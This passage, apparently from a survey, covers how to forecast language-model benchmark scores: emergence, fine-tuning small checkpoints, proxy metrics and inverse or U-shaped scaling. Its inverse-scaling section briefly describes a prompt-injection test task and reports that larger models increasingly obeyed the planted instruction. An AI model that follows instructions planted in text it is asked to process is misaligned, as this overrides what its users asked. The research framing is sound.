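| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | 3 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 78% to 90% in small complete subsets | 2 |
| Zhu | 96 settings | 12 | 79% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |

The dominant first dimension has thus persisted since reasoning models arrived, and it appears even within a single difficult exam. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found one general factor, with almost no separation between subject areas.

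In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI analyzed the data behind its own index and found a weaker first dimension, which accounts for only about half of the variation. The difference may come from the choice of data, since this analysis left out benchmarks created before 2023 and included tests of vision and computer use. A second dimension was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

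These extra dimensions are small but can improve a prediction. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the models' other scores. A single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation on held-out models, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors beat the average only with linear prediction methods, which also fitted best. The best method using only release timing and scale explained 46%. The gap between 46% and 77% gives a rough idea of how much a forecaster loses by predicting before the model has taken any tests.

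Zeng and Papailiopoulos used their two dimensions to fill in missing scores. In a backtest on 27 newly released models, they gave the method five scores from each model and only older models for comparison. Half of its predictions were within 4.83 points of the actual score. Different testing software can move a score by more than 5 points, so this error is close to the noise in the data. Someone who has tested a small model on a few benchmarks can therefore estimate its other scores without running the remaining benchmarks.

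The reason the scores move together is less clear, and it matters for a forecast. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Either would produce a large first dimension in past data. Zhu's results are consistent with the second explanation, since the main factor closely tracks release date and newer models differ from older ones in data and methods as well as scale. If the second explanation is right, a developer who puts most of a new model's training into coding can't count on the usual gains in mathematics, and a forecast of the model's mathematics scores based on the old correlations would be too high.

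## Forecasting tasks on which small models still score at chance

When small models score at chance, their scores don't show whether a larger model will do better. For example, a developer's small runs might score 25.2%, 24.7% and 25.4% on a test with four options per question. A curve fitted to these scores is flat and extrapolates to about 25%, but the scores are equally consistent with a target model that gets 70%, because a sigmoid is flat at its lower end and the flat part doesn't show where the rise begins. A forecaster can sometimes get around this by drawing thousands of samples per problem, though not on multiple-choice questions, or by fitting a curve to other developers' stronger models, if those models score above chance.

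### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper lists dozens of examples, with the training compute at which each first appeared.

| Task | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13B | 2.3 × 10^22 |
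| MMLU | GPT-3, 175B | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Gopher, 280B | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM, 540B | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows how a flat curve can mislead. When the largest GPT-3 scored at chance on Word in Context, its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

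These thresholds depend on more than the task. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower them, and Phi-2 later scored well above chance on MMLU with less than a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from the scoring rule. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right, the accuracy is roughly p^L. The example below shows the accuracy on a five-token answer if the loss per token halves with each larger model.

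| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second might get one or two right. Accuracy then seems to rise suddenly, although the number of wrong tokens has been falling all along.

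Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the original scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. They concluded that some published examples of emergent abilities were artifacts of measurement, but did not rule out that language models can have such abilities.

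Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while the score stayed flat, but they could not predict from the loss when the score would start to rise. They also pointed out that partial credit can't fully explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers.

Multiple-choice tests have since supplied some of the best evidence that changing the metric doesn't always reveal progress while scores are at chance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the same data. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of twelve benchmarks, but on the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese benchmarks), models of every size stayed at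 chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. On the two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the probability the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until that point.

The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues explain that this wasn't progress on the task. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% gets a better score, 0.75, but is no more able to identify the right answer. Before the threshold, no model beat 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that the jumps of another model family, LaMDA, disappeared on multiple-choice tasks. A smooth curve of this kind therefore needs checking against the score for uniform guessing.

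Snell and colleagues also found that scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA stayed flat and then rose, even under a continuous measure based on log probability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and transcription from phonetic symbols as other tasks on which scores still jump after a change of metric.

Test format may explain some of this disagreement. Small models can't reliably answer MMLU questions by letter, but Bhagia and colleagues got a usable trend from the OLMo 2 ladder by scoring the text of each option instead. A forecaster should therefore try another format before concluding that small models show no progress.

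Randomness in training can also affect whether and when a model learns a task. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but at smaller sizes some never did. In the runs that succeeded, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped, at a different time in each run.

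The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns from just after the jump into the checkpoint from just before it, and that checkpoint gained much of the missing ability. This is good evidence that some jumps happen inside the model, though each test used a single prompt and a benchmark score averages over many.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that, on an addition task, small models trained from different random seeds split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. Performance on the same task could therefore appear to improve gradually with model size or jump suddenly, depending on which seed was used at each size. Near the size where scores jump, one small run per size is weak evidence, and a probability of success would be a better forecast than a single score. The *International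 AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are, and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

A forecaster only needs to find a measurement that changes in small models before the score does, which doesn't require settling the whole dispute. For short exact answers, token probabilities often work. If those don't change either, the forecaster can fine-tune the small models or give them a different test.

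### Fine-tuning small models to locate the rise

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when models begin to score above chance on a task, using only models that haven't reached that point. Their method relies on their observation that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task made its score begin to rise at an earlier stage of pretraining, and that more examples made this happen earlier still.

They describe a benchmark score as flat down to a certain pretraining loss and then rising in a straight line:

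score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope, and E is the point of emergence. They used loss instead of compute because models of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores, both before and after fine-tuning. This let them use checkpoints from a single pretraining run in place of many small runs.

The next step is to fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of data. The point of emergence then depends on the number of examples, D:

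E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fitted k, α and C together with A and B, giving more weight to the smallest amounts of data. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, such as five for MMLU. This gives the point at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to beat chance.

As an invented example, take k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.80, with natural logs.

| Examples | Loss at which the score starts to rise |
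|---|---|
| 1,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.28 |
| 300 (fine-tuning) | 2.13 |
| 100 (fine-tuning) | 2.01 |
| 5 (in the prompt) | 1.83 (forecast) |

If the developer's best small checkpoint has a loss of 1.95, it scores at chance with an ordinary prompt but is past all three fine-tuned thresholds, so the developer can measure those thresholds. If the target model's forecast loss is 1.75, the target should score above chance.

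Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open model family. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. CoLA, one of the four benchmarks, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The last column, reach, compares the compute of the first model to beat chance with that of the most advanced checkpoint needed for a successful forecast.

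| Benchmark | Actual point of emergence (loss) | Forecast | 90% interval | Reach in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.855 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 2.006 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.830 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.769 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 2.3 times |

All four forecasts met the researchers' standard for success, an error of less than 0.1 nats (units of the natural log) in loss. The intervals were less reliable, since those for MMLU and CoLA did not contain the actual value.

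The forecasts also depended heavily on which data went into the fit. For CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. Snell and colleagues drew two random sets of fine-tuning examples at each size. Fitting to only the first set gave a CommonsenseQA error of 1.557, compared with 0.035 for only the second. A developer could not have detected the failed fits from their intervals, which were also far from the actual value. The GSM8K forecasts were much more stable. A developer could repeat the fit with different checkpoints and subsets left out, and distrust a forecast that changes a lot.

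Snell and colleagues made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero (0.16% for the largest, with 70 billion parameters). After fine-tuning all three sizes on APPS problems, they predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. A model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss under the Llama 2 scaling law, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion. Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta did not release a larger model trained on the same data.

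The APPS figures also show that an error of 0.1 in loss is not small. If reducing the loss by 0.15 takes more than four times as many parameters, a forecast could meet the standard for success and still be wrong about the required model size by a factor of two or more.

The method needs task examples for fine-tuning, which many benchmarks lack. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on its validation questions. The method also needs checkpoints close enough to the threshold that fine-tuning can raise their scores above chance. LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning. Changing the number of examples in the prompt, or training a prompt prefix without changing the model's weights, had almost no effect.

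Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. The extrapolation could fail for a task that combines many skills, since training on a few hundred examples may not teach them all. It could also fail if the target model has a very different architecture, because equal loss might no longer mean equal ability.

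Even a successful forecast gives only the point where the score starts to rise. Snell and colleagues chose the straight line because it marks that point clearly, and did not test whether it predicts scores beyond it. The result is most useful for forecasting whether a planned model will beat chance. The forecast also extends only about 4 times ahead, compared with 1,000 times for OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which covered problems that the small models could already sometimes solve.

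### Testing small models on expert solutions

A forecaster can measure how well a small model predicts each token of a correct solution, instead of fine-tuning the model. A model that could never solve a competition problem may still assign a fairly high probability to the correct next step when given the earlier steps.

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, built their method, rBridge, on this idea. A frontier model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and the small model's loss on that text serves as the measurement. Koh and colleagues multiply the loss on each token by a weight:

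weighted loss = −log p(token) × w

Here p is the small model's probability for the token, and w is the frontier model's confidence in it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This weighting is meant to count line breaks and style less than steps the solution depends on. Since the two models may split text into different tokens, the method assigns the frontier model's confidence to individual letters and then averages over each of the small model's tokens.

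To test rBridge, Koh and colleagues compared a 1-billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion parameters at 15 matching points in training. They fitted a curve to predict the larger model's score from a measurement on the small model, leaving out a fifth of the points at a time. The table gives the average error in percentage points on mathematics, science, common-sense and coding benchmarks.

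| Measurement on the 1B model | Error for 13B | Error for 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own benchmark score | 3.7 | 19.8 |
| Its score after fine-tuning | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Loss on the frontier model's reasoning | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same loss with weights (rBridge) | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from using the written reasoning, and little from the weights. The poor result for fine-tuning doesn't refute Snell and colleagues' method, because Koh and colleagues used the fine-tuned score directly, without varying the amount of data or extrapolating to the few-shot case.

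These errors are small partly because the curve was fitted to scores from the large model at earlier and later points in its training. A developer who hasn't trained a model of that size can't fit such a curve. Koh and colleagues' last experiment is closer to a real forecast. They fitted the curve to models trained on one dataset, then used it to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. The only input from the new dataset was a 1-billion-parameter model trained on it.

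| Benchmark | Old dataset, actual | New dataset, actual | New dataset, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| MATH500 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9% | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| MMLU Pro (science and engineering) | 10.2% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4% | 44.6% | 54.3% |

rBridge's average error was 2.5 points, half the 5.0 points from assuming that the new model would match the old one. It correctly predicted the direction of change on all five benchmarks but missed most of the large drop on CommonsenseQA. The test provides little evidence about forecasting strong reasoning, since the 7-billion-parameter models still scored near the 10% expected from guessing on a ten-option test like MMLU Pro. For a developer that already has a model of the target size and wants to change the data, rBridge is a fairly informative check that takes little compute.

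Patel, Reddy and colleagues, in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, take more measurements from each solution. At every token they record ten statistics, such as the loss, whether the expert's token is among the model's top five choices, and how uncertain the model is. They average each statistic in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. This produces 80 proxy metrics, each of the form

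Φ = Σ (m × w) / Σ w,

where m is the statistic at a token and w is its weight. Suppose a model's first choice matches the expert at three easy tokens with weights of 0.1 each, but not at a difficult one with a weight of 0.7. Its unweighted agreement is 75% and its weighted agreement is 30%. The method needs only the text of the solutions, so the expert can be a person or a model whose probabilities are not public.

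Patel and colleagues first used the metrics to rank 18 finished reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They used four of the benchmarks to learn how to combine the 80 metrics and tested the ranking on the other two, repeating this for every possible pair. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Loss on web text reached 0.36 and rBridge 0.33. The combination also did better than the best single metric, chosen without seeing the test benchmarks, which reached 0.54.

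A metric can have a high rank correlation with task scores without predicting the scores themselves. If three models score 20%, 22% and 60%, a metric that puts them in the right order has a rank correlation of 1, even if it doesn't show that the third is far ahead. To turn a rank into a percentage, a forecaster still has to fit a curve to known scores above chance, and there are none when every available model is at chance.

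Choosing pretraining data only requires ranking the candidate datasets. Patel and colleagues used models with 4 to 90 million parameters from DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 datasets, to predict which datasets produced better 1-billion-parameter models. With one proxy metric, they ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly using about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. Reaching the same accuracy by comparing the small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy. However, the metric was the best of 80 on this same test, so a developer who had to choose one beforehand might do worse. On a similar test with the same 25 datasets but only two benchmarks, rBridge ordered 80.8% of pairs correctly.

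### Forecasts made during the run

Patel and colleagues did forecast actual scores in one experiment, but for a model that was already being trained. They fitted curves of accuracy against a proxy metric using OLMo-3-7B checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps, then used the curves to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. The average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute.

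The proxy metric's advantage varied by benchmark. On HellaSwag, it was off by 0.3 points and the other two by about 10. On OpenBookQA, it was off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. It was the most accurate of the three on five of the ten benchmarks, all of which were fairly easy. On the six hard benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated only the proxy metrics, over about 4 times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each metric's range. This shows that the proxy metrics change predictably, but it doesn't show when the benchmark scores will rise above chance.

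A signal inside a model can sometimes help predict when the model will learn a task. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random seed, and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. A component that attends to the previous token forms first, and its appearance gave about 975 steps of warning, or 15% of the run. The predicted intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the actual time for all 15 models held out from the fit.

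Howe also built an artificial language in which that component was useful for other reasons. In that language, the same rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model couldn't learn to copy. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required early signs of copying, but this approach works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know.

None of these signals is available before the target model starts training. To use a proxy metric that early, a developer would have to measure it on small runs of several sizes and extrapolate to the target's size. Patel and colleagues tested their power laws only within a single model's training run, and left open whether the laws hold across model sizes.

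## Checking whether scores rise steadily with scale

The power laws and sigmoids that convert compute or loss into a score never change direction, so if the score falls across the small runs, the fitted curve keeps falling, however well it fits them. The best-known example of a falling trend that reversed is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which each question describes a bet and its outcome and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the odds, not the outcome. In OpenAI's results, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and fell again for GPT-3.5. A curve fitted to those four points would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, which scored about 100%. A two-step forecast would have failed too, because even with the correct loss, the curve that converts loss into a score would have sloped the wrong way.

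### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Hindsight Neglect came from a public contest for tasks that show inverse scaling, meaning that scores fall as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results. Each entry included at least 300 questions and a plot of GPT-3's scores. The organizers then tested the questions on other model families, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP.

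The contest drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, and none won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, partly because many submissions did not convincingly show that the failure they tested would matter in practice. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four proposed causes of failure.

| Proposed cause | Task | Example | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer |
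|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains the typo "prios" | prios | priors |
| Strong prior | Memo Trap | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| Strong prior | Redefine | If π now means 462, what is its first digit? | 4 | 3 |
| Strong prior | Prompt Injection | Copy out a sentence that orders the reader to list the Seven Dwarves | The sentence | The list |
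| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Yes | No |
| Distractor task | Pattern Match Suppression | Continue A, B, A, B, A with an unexpected symbol | A | B |
| Distractor task | NeQA | A beagle is not a type of what: dog or pigeon? | Pigeon | Dog |
| Distractor task | Sig Figs | Round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits | 94000 | 93786.33 |
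| Distractor task | Into the Unknown | Which fact helps explain why Eric dropped his plan to make fish tacos? | A guest has a gluten allergy | He had all the ingredients |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | A bet had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. It won. Was it the right decision? | No | Yes |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve −11 = c − 50, after nine examples with the answer 39 and a last one with the answer 35 | 39 | 35 |

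A strong prior causes errors when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining. Larger models have memorized the proverb about absence more thoroughly, so they are less likely to end it differently when the prompt asks them to. Unwanted imitation means repeating mistakes from the training text, such as the errors people often make with modus tollens. In a distractor task, the question contains or resembles an easier one, which the model may answer instead. Misleading examples have correct answers but also fit a wrong rule. In the Hindsight Neglect prompt, every good bet in the examples wins and every bad one loses, so a model can learn to judge bets by their outcome.

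On most of the contest's winning tasks, scores tended to fall as models got larger in most of the model families tested, so inverse scaling can extend across families. The contest doesn't show how common inverse scaling is on ordinary benchmarks, because entrants were looking for tasks that showed it.

### Trends that turn around

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the eleven tasks to four PaLM models with 1 to 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores kept falling on only four tasks: Redefine, Prompt Injection, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown. Scores rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra. On the other six, including Hindsight Neglect, they fell and then recovered, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling.

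Some of these recoveries are slight. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. With only four model sizes, a U shape can also depend on a single point. GPT-4 provides further evidence, although it may not belong to the same series as the earlier GPT models. It did well on Modus Tollens, Repetitive Algebra and Into the Unknown but scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

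Scores can also rise with scale and then fall. On Prompt Injection, small models improved until about 10^21 FLOP, as they learned to copy the pattern in the examples. Beyond that, every model family got worse, because larger models increasingly followed the planted instruction. The largest of the small runs for OLMo 2 used 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so a similar set of runs would end near the turning point and show mostly improvement.

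Wei and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks explain the U shape. A small model can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so it guesses. A medium-sized model has learned only the distractor task and confidently gives the wrong answer. A large model can also do the real task.

A simple calculation shows how two steadily improving skills can produce a falling score. Suppose a model taking a two-option test like NeQA recognizes the association (a beagle is a dog) on a share a of the questions and guesses on the rest. On a share n of the questions it recognizes, it also takes account of the word "not". Its accuracy is then

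0.5(1 − a) + an.

| Model | Recognizes the association (a) | Also handles "not" (n) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| Medium | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Large | 90% | 30% | 32% |
| Largest | 98% | 90% | 89% |

A forecaster could measure the first skill by asking the small models the same questions without "not". If that score is rising, the score on the original questions will probably fall below chance. A score well below chance also shows that a model can tell the options apart but consistently chooses the wrong one, so one further skill could raise the score quickly. It is much harder to forecast when the score will recover, because that depends on n, which is zero in the small models.

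Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative and did not test it. They also warn that measuring the distractor task separately would be imperfect, because the two tasks can interact. The explanation best fits distractor tasks and misleading examples. McKenzie and colleagues find it harder to say whether performance should recover on tasks with strong priors or unwanted imitation, and they know of no way to predict the scale at which the trend on a given task will reverse. A trend can also reverse more than once, as on Resisting Correction, where the accuracy of Anthropic's largest test model changed direction several times during a single training run.

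### How common irregular trends are

Lourie, Hu and Cho's finding that only 39% of cases scale predictably comes from 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used to test their models. On 18 of them, the score followed a straight line after the loss was suitably transformed. On the other 28, the score got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no clear trend, or fitted a sigmoid better than a line. A forecaster who plans to fit a sigmoid can also use the tasks in that last group, so the share of usable tasks is somewhat higher than 39%.

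Small models probably account for many of the remaining failures. Gadre and colleagues limited their own forecast to 17 tasks on which a small model clearly beat chance. On the other tasks, most of the smaller models may have been guessing, so their scores would look like noise or show no trend. The Apple team also left out models close to chance when fitting its direct law. Short benchmarks add to the problem because their scores are noisier.

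Poorly tuned small runs can also hide a trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size and kept the best, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models needed less searching. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The experiment tested predictions of loss, which are also the first step in a two-step forecast of task performance.

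Small models and noise explain only some of what Lourie, Hu and Cho found. They compared the Gadre results with a second collection of models on ten tasks. Both collections included models trained on C4, and both groups of researchers put worked examples in the prompt. The two setups differed in details such as the architecture, the wording of the prompts and the number of examples, and these differences were enough to change the trend on the same task completely. Changing the validation text used to measure the loss could also change which pretraining dataset looked best for a given task. A likely reason is that a model has an unusually low loss on text that resembles its training data, which makes its benchmark score look poor for that loss.

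The 39% figure is therefore a reasonable warning for someone who picks a task at random and fits a line, but it is probably too pessimistic for a forecaster who chooses large benchmarks on which small models already beat chance and keeps the prompts and validation text fixed.

### Curves that can bend

One response to irregular trends is a more flexible formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws with smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one break, the formula is

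y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here y is a measure such as the error rate, and x is compute, model size or data. The break is at d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. When a = 0, the slope on logarithmic axes is −c₀ before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) after it. If the two slopes have opposite signs, the curve reverses direction, which an ordinary power law cannot do. Each extra break adds three constants.

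In an invented example, the error rate rises by a factor of 1.26 with each tenfold increase in compute, until a fairly sharp break at 10^22 FLOP. (The constants are a = 0, c₀ = −0.1, c₁ = 0.4 and f = 0.25.)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error rate without a break | Error rate with a break |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 32% | 32% |
| 10^20 | 40% | 40% |
| 10^21 | 50% | 50% |
| 10^22 | 63% | 59% |
| 10^23 | 80% | 32% |

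At 10^21 FLOP, the two curves differ by 0.0005 percentage points. No realistic benchmark could detect a difference that small, so a developer whose small runs stop there cannot tell which curve the target model will follow.

Caballero and colleagues found the same limit when they trained very small models to add four-digit numbers. Performance had a sharp break at around 415 training examples, where it began to improve much faster. Although they averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size, they still needed results from runs with at least 720 examples to extrapolate accurately. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points up to about 415 examples, the location of the break. They conclude that no current method can predict a sharp break far beyond the largest run used for the forecast.

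The formula did well in the paper's tests when predicting results closer to the data. It gave the best extrapolation on 15 of 20 language tasks, while the next best formula did so on two. Only ten of the 20 tasks were benchmark tests, and all ten used a single model size with increasing amounts of data, which is a narrower problem than forecasting a larger model's performance.

NeuNeu, the neural network from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, predicts scores without a formula. It learned from 144 public training runs. Its inputs include a run's accuracies so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, which preserve information that an average loss would discard. Its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic curves (sigmoids), even though the logistic curves received the true future loss and NeuNeu did not. Its uncertainty estimates were also good, with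 77.6% of the actual scores falling in the range meant to contain 80%.

NeuNeu had a different advantage, since it used data from the first 20% of each run to predict the rest. The logistic curves came from other runs and used no accuracies from the run being predicted. A version of NeuNeu that used only the early accuracies, without token probabilities, still beat the logistic curves on nine of ten standard benchmarks, so much of the improvement seems to come from having data from the run itself. For a model the size of Llama 3's largest, the first fifth of training would take about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so NeuNeu can help decide whether to continue such a run but not whether to start it.

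The same test included broken scaling laws, which were also given the true future loss. They beat the logistic curves on only four of the ten benchmarks, so letting a curve bend does not by itself improve the forecast. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was hard for every method. NeuNeu's average error on it was 5.3 points, versus 7.0 for always guessing the task's average score in the training data.

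### Inverse scaling in models of 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence comes mostly from comparing models that have already been trained. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open models from four families, all of which process both images and text. They compared every pair of models within a family on each category of question in eight benchmarks. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). Only 133 of these differences were statistically significant by the usual test, without correcting for the number of comparisons, and chance alone could produce that many.

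Some individual reversals are too large to be luck. On 150 jigsaw questions, the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while the one with 32 billion scored 62%. In the Molmo 2 family, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion one on the same questions by 79% to 59%. Asking the models to reason step by step removed about three quarters of the 375 cases.

Most of the affected curves went up and down instead of falling steadily. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models of a family, the smaller one had such a lead in 9 of 666 comparisons. A reversal is therefore more likely when a developer compares neighboring sizes than when a forecast covers a large increase in scale. The models in a family can also differ in training data, post-training and image processing, so these results don't show that size caused the drop. A ladder of models trained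 with a fixed recipe would avoid much of this problem.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports 115 of 1,485 ordinary benchmark questions on which text models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with 70 billion or more. This is weak evidence of inverse scaling, because Hakim selected the questions for that result and some would qualify by chance. In a more useful follow-up experiment, asking for short answers raised the large models' accuracy on these questions by 26 points and cut the small models' lead from 44 points to 15. On the selected math word problems, the large models moved ahead. At least part of the apparent decline therefore came from how the large models answered under one particular prompt.

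Scores can also fall when models reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which this happens. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85% to 90% with long reasoning. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

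The R1 result compares answers whose length the model chose itself, so confusion may have caused both the length and the errors. On logic puzzles, o3-mini became more accurate when the researchers asked for more reasoning, but when it chose the length itself, its longer answers were worse. With longer reasoning, accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks and declined little even on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Longer reasoning therefore does not generally lower scores, but a forecast for a reasoning model has to specify how much reasoning the test will allow.

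### Checks a forecaster can run

The easiest check is to read some of the questions and their answer key. If the key is wrong, better models will get lower scores. For this reason, the contest organizers had people answer at least 50 questions from each winning task, and their answers matched the key at least 98% of the time. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out Social IQa because one testing program contained incorrect answers. Reading the questions can also reveal a distractor, such as a familiar phrase or an easier question with a different answer. The forecaster can then test the small models on the distractor alone.

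The next step is to split the benchmark by topic and difficulty. On six tasks with apparent emergence, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance on hard questions at first got worse with scale while performance on easy questions improved. The two trends roughly canceled, so overall performance stayed flat until both groups were improving, then rose sharply. Opposite trends within a flat average are a reason not to extrapolate it. Each group needs enough questions that a few answers don't change its score much, since five answers in a group of 20 amount to 25 percentage points.

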